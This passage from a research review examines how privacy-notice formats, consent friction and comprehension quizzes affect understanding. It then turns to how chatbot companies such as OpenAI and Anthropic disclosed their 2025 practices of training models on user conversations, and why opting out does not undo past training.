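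Of the three redesigned phone contracts, the one with the summary table also increased people's confidence the most, and it raised their trust in the company. People felt better informed even though they did worse on questions about anything outside the table. A customer might check the table, see the cancellation fee, and never learn that they would have to pay for calls a thief made on their phone.

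The summaries at the clothing shop had no such side effect, probably because few people were reading the other terms, which were already behind a link. This suggests that a summary is safest when it replaces a bare link and riskier when it sits above text that people would otherwise have read.

Adding icons to a long text can also make it harder to understand. When the team added more than 20 icons to a social media policy of about 1,900 words, comprehension scores fell by 8%. Putting privacy choices directly in the policy had no significant effect on comprehension. The guide suggests that this might still help people choose their settings, which would be reason enough to put a training opt-out next to the sentence about training.

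### Five formats of two real policies

Méndez and Such compared five ways of presenting the OpenAI and TikTok policies. Each of the 454 participants saw one company's policy in one format:

- the ordinary text from the company's website
- a table of data types and uses, modelled on a nutrition label, with extracts that appeared when people moved the cursor over a cell
- the same table with a link to the full policy
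- "scrollytelling", in which animations explained the policy as people scrolled, with the full text alongside
- an interactive chart of who received which data, linked to passages in the policy

After statistical adjustment, accuracy ranged only from 73% to 78%. The table without the link did best and was the only format that reliably beat scrollytelling, by 2.5 percentage points. Kelley and colleagues had also found that standardised tables helped, with a clearer advantage over full text.

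The unadjusted scores show that the table's advantage came entirely from one company's policy:

| Format | OpenAI | TikTok |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 61% | 88% |
| Table | 67% | 85% |
| Table with link | 57% | 88% |
| Scrollytelling | 58% | 87% |
| Interactive chart | 56% | 86% |

The researchers didn't recruit enough people to test whether formats worked differently for the two companies, so the pattern may be due to chance. Their figures also conflict on how ordinary text compares with scrollytelling. Ordinary text is two points lower in the adjusted averages, but higher in the unadjusted scores and the model's coefficients. The uncertainty is too large to say which format is better.

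Comparing two of the formats comes close to testing a layered notice against its first layer alone. The table was a self-contained summary, and adding a link to the full policy made it a layered notice. About 90% of the people who had the link used it, but they did slightly worse than people who had only the table. The difference could be due to chance, and both groups could already read extracts from the policy by hovering over the table. Still, the result gives no evidence that adding the link helped. Méndez and Such suggest that switching between the table and the policy made answers harder to find.

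The formats differed more in how people experienced them. People rated ordinary text as more tiring and less clear than scrollytelling, though they answered about as accurately with both and took roughly four minutes with each. The interactive chart took almost a minute and a half longer than the text and didn't improve accuracy. Many people disliked having to hover over the table for details, and one wrote that it "felt like it was trying to hide things".

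These results come from fairly careful readers. The researchers made everyone spend at least 90 seconds on the policy and excluded 143 people who failed attention checks or whose answers looked random. Format might matter more for people who can leave after ten seconds, because a format that catches their attention would have more chance to help.

### Why the company mattered more than the format

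Averaged over the five formats, people answered about 60% of the statements correctly for OpenAI's policy and 87% for TikTok's, even though TikTok's was more than twice as long. This difference corresponds to the odds ratio of 4.79 and is about five times as large as the difference between the best and worst formats.

Some of the correct answers differed, so the two groups effectively took different tests, and their results don't establish that OpenAI's policy was much harder to understand. Méndez and Such partly draw that conclusion, suggesting that a company's wording may limit what any format can achieve.

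Suppose one statement is that a company shares data with advertisers, which is true of company A and false of company B. If 80% of people assume without checking that all technology companies do this, 80% will be right about A and only 20% about B. A's score would be four times B's even if both policies were equally clear and nobody had read either.

The results by question type are consistent with this problem. On statements that required people to combine or interpret passages, accuracy was about 56% for OpenAI and 90% for TikTok. The gap was smaller on factual statements (63% versus 84%). People who can't find a clear answer probably rely more on what they already believe about a company, and many participants distrusted TikTok. If the right answers for TikTok happened to match that distrust, people could score well without understanding the policy. OpenAI's policy may also have been vaguer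 on these points, which would produce a similar pattern.

The 60% score for OpenAI is hard to interpret without a control group like the one Ebert and colleagues used. It is only ten points above random guessing on true-or-false statements, but people with strong but mistaken expectations could have scored below 50% before reading anything.

People also didn't seem to notice how much their accuracy differed. On a five-point scale, they were only 0.14 points more confident in their answers about TikTok than in those about OpenAI, despite a 27-percentage-point gap in accuracy.

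### Choosing what to leave visible

Given these results, the safest design keeps the main points visible. If a chatbot company has already cut its notice to five short statements, hiding each one behind a heading saves a little space but may leave readers understanding less. Collapsing makes more sense for the long text underneath, which would otherwise push the main points off the screen.

A summary mostly improves understanding of the facts it includes, so these results support the regulators' advice to use the visible part of a notice for surprising practices, such as staff reading some conversations.

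Notices should also show a promise's conditions beside it. Méndez and Such recommend showing conditional or ambiguous wording in place, so that people don't become falsely certain. If the first layer says "We delete your chats after 30 days" but the exception for chats flagged for a safety review is under a collapsed heading, most users will learn a rule that is sometimes wrong. It is better to include the exception in the visible sentence, even if that means leaving out another point.

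Where there is room, designers can put the full terms in a scroll box on the sign-up page. In the clothing shop test, this helped readers with terms that the summaries left out, and it took no extra clicks. But the team didn't test a summary and a scroll box together, and results from the phone contract test suggest that a summary could draw attention away from the text below it. On a phone screen, the box might be too small to help.

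Any test of the finished notice should include questions about facts in the collapsed sections, such as whether turning training off affects old conversations. A company that tested readers only on the visible points could easily miss the kind of failure that McDonald and colleagues found. The phone contract's summary table would have looked successful if readers had been asked only about the points in the table.

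## Does making people spend longer improve understanding?

Xiao and colleagues let people choose how long to look at a policy, so their results can't show whether attention causes understanding. Other researchers have tried to increase attention by making people wait, keeping buttons inactive until people looked at the text, or pointing out passages they had skipped. Much of the recent interest in these methods comes from a proposal to change the law on consent.

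### Making companies prove that people understood

In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) argue that the law often treats people as having consented when they haven't. They propose a standard called demonstrably informed consent, under which a company would need reliable evidence that a person understood the most important terms. Showing those terms and recording a click would no longer be enough. Solove would let companies rely on "murky" consent within limits, but Frischmann and Rajtmajer want the law to recognise consent only when it is real.

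In *Better Digital Contracts with Prosocial Friction-in-Design*, Frischmann and Vardi (2025) make a similar proposal for online contracts in general. They argue that websites train people to click when prompted, and they want to abolish one-click contracts. Nancy Kim (2026), reviewing their article for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, describes the idea as replacing customers' duty to read with a duty on companies to teach. A company can now add a clause to its terms at almost no cost. If it had to teach people what each important clause meant, it might include fewer of them.

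Rules that protect people who don't read would prevent many of the same harms. But *The Duty to Make Contracts Understandable* describes a world in which every term is fair and everyone reads the terms but no one understands them. It argues that contract law should still treat this lack of understanding as a problem. On this view, people should know what they are agreeing to even when the terms won't hurt them.

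To produce the evidence, a company would add friction, which means deliberately slowing the consent process, such as with a minimum wait on each page. It could also add a comprehension gate, which lets people consent only after they pass a test on the terms. Frischmann and Rajtmajer argue that this is affordable because companies already use such methods in online ethics training. But customers can close the page, while employees are usually paid to finish that training.

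### Six versions of one policy

Ma and colleagues tested several kinds of friction. Frischmann and Rajtmajer were both on the team, so two of the people proposing the new standard helped to test it. The 293 parents had to decide whether their child could use KidsZone, an invented learning website, and the researchers didn't tell them that the consent process was the real subject. Everyone got the full privacy policy, which was more than 1,000 words long, in one of six versions:

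- plain text on one page
- the same page with key statements highlighted
- the highlighted page with short explanations in simpler language
- the plain text, followed by slides that went over the key terms as questions and answers, with a minimum of five seconds per slide
- the highlighted text split into six pages, with a minimum of five seconds per page
- the same six timed pages with explanations added

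Parents then took the six-question quiz from memory and needed five correct answers to pass. In three of the groups, those who failed saw which questions they got wrong, but not the right answers. They reviewed the material again, retook the quiz and could consent only if they passed. In the other three groups, parents took the quiz once and could consent whatever their score.

| Version | Median review time | Average score | Passed first time | Passed in the end |
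|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 10 seconds | 52% | 17% | No retake |
| Highlighting | 8 seconds | 54% | 19% | No retake |
| Highlighting and explanations | 39 seconds | 54% | 21% | 35% |
| Timed slides | 70 seconds | 60% | 42% | 54% |
| Timed pages with highlighting | 55 seconds | 63% | 31% | No retake |
| Timed pages with highlighting and explanations | 51 seconds | 52% | 15% | 44% |

The review times and average scores are for the first attempt. The last column, calculated from the published counts, includes parents who passed on either the first attempt or the retake.

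Parents who saw the slides spent seven times as long on the policy as those who saw plain text, and more than twice as many passed. However, the differences in average scores could easily be due to chance (p = .12). Pass rates differed across the six groups (p = .015), but after the researchers corrected for comparing 15 pairs of groups, the only reliable difference was that the slides did better than the timed pages with explanations. Judging by the published counts, the gap between slides and plain text would have a p-value of about .01 by itself but about .14 after the correction.

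The pass mark also favored the slides. Timed pages with highlighting produced a higher average score than the slides but a lower pass rate. The slides seem to have taught some parents a lot and others very little, since the 28 who failed averaged only 42%. If four correct answers had been enough to pass, the slides might not have had the highest pass rate.

Some of the individual scores in the paper, such as 0.14 and 0.43, are multiples of one-seventh, which a six-question quiz can't produce. This may be only an error in describing a few parents, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on small differences.

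### Was it the extra time?

Parents who saw the slides went through the content twice, the second time as a short list of the key terms. The slides slowed people down, but they also selected, shortened and repeated the text, so they can't show the effect of time by itself.

The timed pages allow a fairer comparison, because two pairs of groups had the same text and differed mainly in whether it came on one page or six timed ones. With highlighting alone, timed pages raised the median review time from 8 to 55 seconds and the pass rate from 19% to 31%. When the text also had explanations, timed pages raised the median from 39 to 51 seconds, but the pass rate fell from 21% to 15%. Across both pairs, 22% of parents with timed pages passed first time, compared with 20% of those without, and average scores rose by about a fifth of a question.

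With only about 50 parents in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful benefit from waiting. But more time alone isn't enough. Parents given timed pages with explanations spent five times as long as those given plain text and got the same average score. The explanations gave them more to read in about the same time as the other timed pages, and may have drawn their attention away from the highlighted statements. Ma and colleagues didn't test this, and they warn against attributing a version's results to any single feature.

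Even the longest review times were short. At the average reading speed Brysbaert estimated, 70 seconds is enough to read about 280 words, roughly a quarter of the policy. The experiment mostly compared parents who read very little with parents who read a little more, so it can't show what would happen if people read the whole text.

A smaller experiment also suggests that wording matters more than time spent reading. In the study described in Penn State's *Layout change can make licensing agreements more agreeable*, Waddell, Auriemma and Sundar asked 52 people to install a program that supposedly measured their reflexes. One group saw a normal licence agreement, another had to scroll to the end before accepting it, and a third got a simpler version spread over several windows. People with the simpler version understood more and spent longer on it, but the researchers' analysis linked the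 gain to a better attitude towards the agreement, not to the extra time.

That explanation is uncertain because the groups were small and the researchers asked about attitudes only after people had seen the agreement. People may have liked it because they understood it. *Do we truly have to agree to online Terms and Conditions blindly*, a paper from Karlstad University in Sweden, reports that forced scrolling also affected how aware people were of the terms.

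### What retakes and gates do

About 65% of the 113 parents who retook the KidsZone quiz improved their score. The average gain was about one question in the group with timed pages and a little under one in the two groups without them. Some of this improvement would have happened without any learning, because parents who had been unlucky the first time would tend to do better the second, and parents could rule out answers they had already got wrong. Guessing among the three remaining answers would correct about a third of mistakes, while parents corrected between 45% and 52%, depending on the version. On the question about arbitration, they corrected only 31.5%, about as many as guessing would.

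Parents who retook the quiz also knew what to look for. They could go back to the policy, find the answers to the questions they had missed and ignore everything else. If the quiz covers the terms that matter, this is a reasonable way to teach them, and it is close to what demonstrably informed consent requires. But it is a problem if the company later treats a pass as evidence that the person understood the rest of the policy.

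Requiring parents to pass the quiz, with one retake allowed, would have prevented around half of those in the gated groups from consenting, even after they had gone through the material twice. By the quiz results, 84 of the 151 parents in these groups (56%) never passed. The paper's consent figures don't quite match those results. Based on the consent figures, seven more parents passed in one group and five more in another, which would reduce the share who failed to about 48%.

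How serious that is depends on what the gate controls. If a parent had to pass before the child could use the website, half of the children would be shut out. If the gate covered only an optional use of data, such as training a model on conversations, people who failed could still use the service, but the company could not use their data for that purpose. The gate would then work like a protective default that people could change only by passing a test.

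In the three groups without a gate, 107 of the 110 parents who failed the quiz consented (97.3%), as did 31 of the 32 who passed, so there is no sign that better understanding would have changed the decision. Perhaps parents who understood the policy thought it was acceptable. All the parents were also taking part in a paid study about an unfamiliar website, so they may have had little reason to refuse.

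### Checking whether people are looking

A timer can keep people on a page without getting them to read it. Toreini, Langner and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this in *EyeTC* with software that uses an ordinary webcam to estimate which parts of a text a person has looked at. If someone accepts the terms without reading them, the software highlights the passages they skipped and sends them back.

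The researchers tested it on 62 university students, who thought they were in a study about choosing pictures. Afterwards the students could enter a lottery for an extra €20, but first had to scroll through 914 words of terms and accept them. Everyone then saw a warning that reading legal text is important and had to return to the terms. Half also saw their skipped passages highlighted.

Both groups spent about two minutes on the first visit. On the second, students with highlighting spent an average of 144 seconds, compared with 38 for those who had only the warning. Over both visits, only the students with highlighting spent long enough to read all 914 words at a normal speed. They then answered an average of 10 of 15 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 8.8 for the others.

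This is probably the clearest evidence here that getting people to pay more attention can improve understanding, because both groups had the same text and the researchers randomly assigned the highlighting. But the gain was small for the effort, as about 100 extra seconds of reading produced a little over one more correct answer. The webcam may not have been essential. Toreini and colleagues suggest testing whether highlighting the passages that people usually skip would work just as well without it.

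Students in both groups had strong privacy concerns about eye tracking outside the laboratory. If a chatbot company filmed its users' faces to check whether they had read about its use of their data, it would also have to explain the filming.

In *Look Before You Authorize*, Javed and Shehab (2017) tested a stricter method on a much shorter text, the box listing the data a Facebook app wanted. In one group of 20, people could not click to allow or deny access until an eye tracker had recorded them looking at the list for about three seconds. A second group had to wait three seconds but could look anywhere, and a third could click immediately. The last of three apps asked for people's Social Security numbers, which no app should need.

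People whose gaze controlled the buttons later identified 67% of the requested permissions. Those who only had to wait identified 27%, and those who could click immediately identified 30%. Waiting did make people look at the list of permissions more. The eye tracker recorded an average of 33 fixations on the list for people who only had to wait, compared with 14 for those who could click immediately and 38 for the gaze group. But the amount of looking varied a lot among people who only had to wait, so some must have stared at the list while others ignored it. The researchers had also told the gaze group to look at the permissions, which may have made the list seem important.

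Better knowledge hardly changed what people did. Three of the 20 people in the gaze group refused to hand over their Social Security numbers and nobody in the other two groups refused, but the difference wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. Many people said afterwards that they had found the request strange but accepted it because they were in a laboratory. Some thought they had to accept, although the researchers had told them they could decline.

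### When friction becomes routine

Friction may also stop working because of habituation, in which people respond less and less to something they meet repeatedly without consequences. *Don't accept all and continue*, by Gerber, Stöver and colleagues, describes how most people accept or reject all optional tracking out of habit instead of deciding separately for each website.

Javed and Shehab tested habituation with 45 other people, who answered 30 app requests in a row. The first 20 asked only for public profile information, and the last ten also asked for a Social Security number. By then, people who had to wait averaged 19 fixations on the list, hardly more than the 16.5 for people who didn't. The gaze group still averaged 40 and identified 90% of the permissions, compared with 53% for the group that waited. People with no wait identified 60%, which didn't differ significantly from either.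 The groups again showed no reliable difference in refusing the dangerous request.

Gaze control can't wear off in the same way as a timer, because the buttons stay inactive until the person looks. But people may still stop thinking about what they see. The 30 requests took only two or three minutes, so the experiment provides little evidence about someone who has seen the same screen every week for a year.

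Requiring people to interact with the information has had less success. In *The Dilemma of User Engagement in Privacy Notices*, a laboratory study of 80 people, Karegar, Pettersson and Fischer-Hübner (2020) compared dragging and dropping, swiping and ticking boxes with an ordinary consent form. Dragging and dropping made people pay more attention to the list of data the service wanted, but the advantage disappeared once they had seen several forms. *Interactive friction in consent forms*, a Radboud University thesis, reports an online experiment with 216 people. Making them interact with the information before consenting did not improve attention or deliberation more than other designs did.

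A quiz should be harder to get used to, because new questions require new answers. But if a company reused the same questions, users would soon remember the answers or find them online. People could also ask an AI assistant to take the quiz for them, and the results would then not measure their own understanding.

### Who bears the cost

One objection to friction is the time it takes. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the median parent needed about two minutes for the plain text and quiz, and two and a half minutes with the slides. The increase was smaller than the review times suggest, because parents who had seen the slides finished the quiz faster. Going through a process like this at each of the 1,462 websites that McDonald and Cranor assumed an American visits in a year would take about 62 hours, not counting retakes.

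Supporters would limit the use of quizzes. Ma and colleagues recommend the lightest friction that gives good enough evidence, with stronger versions for riskier terms. Frischmann and Vardi would probably add that the delay is partly intentional, since companies that had to teach their terms would have a reason to write fewer. That argument works only if the delay drives customers away. A company that people can't easily avoid could keep its long list of terms and leave users to spend the extra time.

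About 17% of parents given plain text said the process felt like a burden, compared with 31% of those given slides and 44% of those given timed pages and explanations. Having to retake the quiz may explain much of this difference, because only 25% said so among parents given timed pages with highlighting, none of whom had to retake it.

A gate can also exclude people unequally. On the first try, 12% of parents with a high school education or less passed the KidsZone quiz, compared with 32% of those with a graduate degree. A second attempt may narrow the gap. Among those who retook the quiz, 26% of the less educated group passed and none of those with a graduate degree did. At those rates, about a third of each group would eventually pass. This estimate is very rough because the groups were small and only half of the versions offered a retake.

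*Mobility-Based Smartphone Digital Phenotypes for Unobtrusively Capturing Everyday Cognition*, a study of 37 older adults, found a similar pattern on a consent quiz for medical research. People with more education scored higher, and White participants scored higher than Black participants, even after the researchers accounted for education. But the average score was 97%, and nobody scored below 80% on the first attempt. The research team had explained the study to participants at their first visit, which may be why so many did well. A company signing up millions of users can't explain its terms to each one personally, but it could let them ask questions before the test.

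Some research apps have already required members of the public to pass a quiz before continuing. *The mPower study, Parkinson disease mobile data collected using ResearchKit* describes an iPhone app whose quiz had five questions about the study's aims, users' rights and how the study would share their data. According to *Formative Evaluation of Participant Experience With Mobile eConsent*, the app told people about the quiz in advance. People who know a quiz is coming have more reason to read the information first.

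Requiring people to pass a quiz can turn many of them away. In *The Healthy Pregnancy Research Program*, 6,558 people reached the first quiz question in the study's app, 2,186 failed, and 3,777 (58%) eventually passed. Some of those who dropped out may only have been trying out the app. Only 0.4% to 3.8% of people opened the detailed, collapsed "learn more" text on any given topic before the quiz, so if they knew a quiz was coming, that didn't lead many of them to open it.

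In medical research, it can be right to turn away people who don't understand a study. This is harder to justify for a service people need for work or school. Requiring them to understand the terms first could exclude those who have the most trouble with legal text, unless the company offers a version without the disputed use of data.

The First Amendment, which protects free speech, is another obstacle in the United States. Frischmann and Benesch note that courts have often used it to strike down rules on how companies communicate. They argue that lawmakers can treat required friction like a limit on the time, place or manner of speech, which courts accept more readily than a limit on its content. A five-second wait fits the first category better than a rule telling companies what to teach and test.

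A company that writes its own quiz also wants people to pass, so it may choose simple questions or include absurd wrong answers. It could ask whether users can delete their account but not whether deletion affects a trained model. Passing would then strengthen the company's legal position even if users had learned nothing that might have made them refuse, which is close to Solove's worry about stricter consent procedures. A regulator could reduce this risk by setting the questions itself, or by requiring companies to test their quizzes on people who haven't seen the notice, since a quiz that most of them pass is no evidence that the notice taught users anything.

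## Notices about chatbot conversations and training data

Most of the experiments described so far used shops, insurers, social networks or invented apps, although Méndez and Such included one of OpenAI's policies. Shoppers at a checkout know which details they are about to hand over, but people who accept a chatbot's terms don't know what they will share with it months later, such as a biopsy report they want explained.

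Conversations can also reveal more than a form. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that a chat might show not only that someone has HIV but how they caught it. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users and found that 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Even so, 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances.

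The findings about how little people read probably also apply to chatbots, since their policies are long and their Accept buttons are easy to press. Overlooking a sentence about training may have more serious consequences than overlooking a shop's returns policy, though, because the user may contribute years of private conversations.

### What six companies disclosed in 2025

King and colleagues studied chatbots from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They collected 28 documents, mostly as they stood in May 2025, by following links from each company's main privacy policy and opening new accounts to see which documents appeared during sign-up and in the settings. They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on conversations by default, taking into account a change that Anthropic announced in August 2025.

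| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Offers an opt-out | Keeps chats indefinitely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Not specified in its policies | Not specified | Yes |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, after the August change | Yes | No |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | Not specified | Yes |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

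Google's opt-out is unclear because the researchers list one in their table but write elsewhere that Google gave no clear route to it. All six companies, including any with a "No" in the last column, seemed to keep some conversations indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Google kept Gemini chats for 18 months unless the user chose three or 36, but it kept chats for three years if its human reviewers had read them. Several companies changed their policies during the study, so these entries describe 2025 and may not match today's settings.

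For OpenAI, the researchers had to read six documents: the main policy, an addendum on data processing and four FAQ pages. OpenAI's 2024 policy alone takes 12 minutes to read. If the other five documents averaged 600 words each (an assumed figure), reading all six would take about 25 minutes, not counting the time needed to find them.

European regulators describe layering as an overview first, with the entire text available in one place. The companies' policies don't fit that description, because in nearly every case King and colleagues found practices in the secondary documents that the company had left out of its main policy. Someone who read the whole main policy could still miss how the company used conversations for training. The researchers also report that most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to the secondary documents.

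Amazon's short notice was more informative than its written policies, which didn't mention training on chats. The notice, on Nova's chat screen, warned that Amazon might keep and review conversations to improve its services, including AI models. King and colleagues had to rely on it to classify the company. Some of the other companies' secondary pages were also clearer than their main policies and easier to reach from the chat. A user might do better to start with those pages, but couldn't tell whether they were complete.

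Some companies also don't say whether they train on teenagers' chats. Microsoft said it didn't train Copilot on chats from logged-in users under 18, and Google said it used teenagers' chats only if they opted in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accepted teenagers without describing any special treatment, so King and colleagues inferred that these companies probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* describes a proposed class action alleging that OpenAI trained on children's conversations without valid consent.

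A first layer might also need to mention human review. Google and OpenAI both disclosed that people read some conversations, and both advised users not to type anything they wouldn't want others to see. That advice helps only people who see it before they type. Two ChatGPT users allege in another proposed class action that OpenAI misled them about how private their chats were (Law360, *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*).

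Business customers usually get the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, kept organisations' data out of training unless they opted in. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about careful readers may apply here. Large organisations can pay lawyers to read the terms, but their protection doesn't extend to someone using the same chatbot at home.

### How Anthropic changed Claude's terms

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on people's conversations with Claude only if they had opted in. The company announced a new system in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August. The new system applied to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to business, government or education customers, or to developers using Claude through Anthropic's programming interface.

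Existing users saw a pop-up asking them to accept the new terms and choose whether Anthropic could train on their chats. They had until 8 October 2025, after which they had to choose before they could keep using Claude. Some early reports gave deadlines in late September. New users chose during sign-up, and anyone could change the setting later.

Anthropic would also store conversations for five years if the user allowed training and 30 days if not. The new rules covered only new chats and old ones that the user resumed. Anthropic promised not to use deleted conversations in future training.

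Anthropic presented the change as giving users a choice and told them, "You're always in control of this setting." It said their data would help it detect harmful content more accurately, with fewer false alarms, and improve future models' coding and reasoning.

Critics objected to the layout of the pop-up. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent*, it had a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" option and a small training switch that was already on. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention the switch's default setting, but The Decoder published a screenshot.

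Both accounts can be accurate. Users could turn training off, but those who pressed the most obvious button without touching the switch agreed to it. The pop-up avoided one common failure by showing existing users the question directly instead of putting it behind a link. For the same reason, people in Ebert and colleagues' experiment remembered much more when a short notice had its own screen than when they were given a link. But that result doesn't show that people notice a preset switch beside a large button.

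A high acceptance rate wouldn't show how many users were willing to have their chats used for training. Suppose 40 out of 100 users would object if they thought about it, but only ten notice the switch and turn it off. The acceptance rate would be 90%, although 30 of those 90 users would have objected. Anthropic could have tested for this by showing some users two equally prominent buttons with neither selected. Its announcement includes no figures on how many people noticed the switch, left it on or understood what it did.

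The Decoder also argues that the design was unlawful in Europe, because a pre-ticked box isn't valid consent under the GDPR. That objection is strongest if Anthropic relied on consent. But Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, notes that the revised policy also refers to the company's "legitimate interest" in ensuring that AI has a positive impact on society. If Anthropic relied on that ground for training, a regulator would have to consider whether its interest outweighed users' rights and whether users had a fair chance to object. King and colleagues found that every company that mentioned the GDPR in its policies claimed legitimate interests. A preset switch is just as easy for users to miss whichever legal ground the company chooses.

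### What users believe about training and deletion

Many people don't know that there is anything to opt out of. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 906 British adults who used chatbots at least once a week. Most were unaware that companies could train models on their data and that they could opt out. Awareness may have grown since then, partly through publicity about changes like Anthropic's. But these were regular users, who had more chance than most people to come across the setting.

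*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a study of British users by Malki and colleagues, few participants used the privacy controls, and many had mistaken expectations about what opting out of training or deleting data would do. Notices therefore need to both tell people that these settings exist and correct mistaken assumptions about their effects.

Tran and colleagues' survey gives some idea of what people would want if they did know. Each of the 300 participants judged 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared their ChatGPT conversations with another organisation. The researchers randomly varied who received the chats, for what purpose, and whether the user had given consent. Asking for consent, anonymising the data and removing personal details all made people more comfortable. The purpose made no detectable difference, whether it was training future AI models,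 research or advertising.

This suggests that people care about being asked, which supports leaving training off until they agree. But the scenarios involved passing chats to organisations such as hospitals, insurers and technology companies, and people may feel differently about the company that already has the conversation. Participants were also rating hypothetical situations, and in practice they might press Accept without reading the question.

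### Why opting out does not undo past training

Some facts about training are hard to grasp even for people who read the notice. A company trains a language model by repeatedly adjusting billions of numbers inside it to make it better at predicting text. Each conversation in the training data changes many of those numbers slightly, as does every other text. The company can delete its copy of a conversation, but the finished model has no separate file of what it learned from it. King and colleagues call it practically impossible to isolate the effect of any one piece of training data.

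Suppose a Claude user discusses her divorce in November with the training setting on. In January Anthropic uses the conversation to train a model. She deletes the chat in February and turns the setting off in March. Under the terms announced in August 2025, Anthropic would keep the deleted chat out of future training, but the model it trained in January would not change. Her chat might have had no noticeable effect on that model, but language models sometimes reproduce personal details from their training data, and she has no practical way to check whether this one would reproduce hers.

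The surest remedy is to discard the model and train another without the data. According to King and colleagues, the US Federal Trade Commission made three companies delete both personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it, but as of 2025 it had not required this of a large chatbot developer.

"Delete" can therefore mean removing a chat from the user's screen, removing the company's stored copy, or removing what a model learned. A company could explain the limit in two sentences, which is short enough for a first layer: "If you turn this off, we won't use your new chats for training. Models we have already trained will not change." Writing only "You can opt out at any time" is accurate, but it can lead people to make the mistake that Malki and colleagues found.

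Exceptions cause further problems. Reopening an old chat could bring it under Claude's new terms. Wheeler reports that even after users opt out, Anthropic may still process chats that are flagged for safety review or that users report through its feedback tools. Someone who clicks "thumbs down" on a bad answer may not realise that this submits the conversation. Anthropic announced that it would keep feedback for five years too.

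People also struggle to predict what a chatbot company could learn from an ordinary message. Wang and colleagues showed 240 Americans short texts from which a language model could infer a personal detail, such as the writer's age, income or location. Participants were only slightly better than chance at identifying that detail. When they rewrote the texts to hide the detail, they succeeded 28% of the time. Paraphrasing was their most common approach but the least effective, and making details vaguer worked better. ChatGPT's rewrites were more successful than theirs.

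The texts were artificial online comments, so people might judge their own chats more accurately. Still, the result shows a weakness in notices that list "information you provide". A reader can understand that phrase and not realise that it might include her income, because she never typed it.

### Warnings while people type

Unlike most shops, a chatbot company can check what a person is about to send and warn them first. This would be one way to carry out Calo's proposal for more specific notices.

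In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) tested such a warning with ten computer science students. The students used a copy of ChatGPT for tasks such as summarising emails and searching a housing contract. The researchers put invented personal details in the documents and didn't reveal that the study was about privacy. In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send a name, address, phone number, email address, date of birth or Social Security number. It let students mask the details and had shortcuts to two settings, including the training opt-out.

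Without the panel, eight of the ten students showed no sign of thinking about privacy, and none looked for the training opt-out, although it was in the settings menu, as it is in ChatGPT. With the panel, eight explored the privacy settings and four opted out of training. Of the nine who tried to send personal details, three masked everything the panel flagged, five masked some of it and one masked nothing.

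This is encouraging but weak evidence. The sample was tiny. Every student used the panel in the second session, so practice or guessing the study's purpose could explain some of the change. Computer science students may also find privacy settings easier to use than most people do.

The same researchers analysed surveys of these ten students in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026). At least a week after the second session, all ten could describe ways of masking details, compared with three before the study. But only one mentioned opting out of training, down from two. The students seem to have remembered what they had practised repeatedly, but not a setting they had needed to change only once. That may not matter much, because someone who has turned training off doesn't need to remember how.

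The panel also had a collapsed section, headed "FAQs", on how to judge what is sensitive. Only two students opened it, and one read parts of it. Another student said she hadn't needed the FAQs because the panel was easy to use, so she had apparently taken them for instructions. A heading such as "Can this chat identify you?" might have attracted more readers, although the researchers didn't test one.

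One student said she would opt out, opened the setting, read its description and then left training on. The description matched ChatGPT's own, which King and colleagues quote. Under the label "Improve the model for everyone", OpenAI told users that sharing made ChatGPT better for them and everybody else. King and colleagues argue that this wording makes people feel guilty about refusing. One student's choice can't establish that, and she may simply have been persuaded by the description, which gave only the case for sharing.

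Warnings can also give people a false sense of security. The researchers deliberately left bank account and insurance numbers out of the panel's checks. Four students noticed such details or suspected that the panel had missed something but did nothing, and only one looked for more to remove. Another student stopped masking details after he turned off training and the chatbot's memory. Opting out of training doesn't stop a company from storing a conversation, so he may have given up more protection than he realised. Two students found the repeated interruptions tedious, and this kind of tedium often leads to habituation.

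### Who can use public summaries of training data

Some laws require AI companies to tell the public about their training data, which is different from telling users about their own chats. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training content. California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013), which took effect in 2026, requires developers to post a high-level description of their datasets. King and colleagues expected the California law to have a limited effect because the summaries can be very general and the law is hard to enforce.

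These summaries are mainly useful to people who investigate companies or assert rights against them. Publishers might learn that a company collected text from websites like theirs, and researchers could compare several developers. Journalists could check whether a company that promises not to train on users' uploaded files lists such files as a source.

An ordinary user can learn less from a public summary of training data. If the summary lists "user conversations" as a source, someone who turned training off halfway through the year still can't tell whether the company used any of her chats. The summary also describes training that has already happened, so it comes too late for her to object. She needs a notice next to the training setting, and others can use the public summary to check whether that notice is true.

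### When a company treats acceptance as consent

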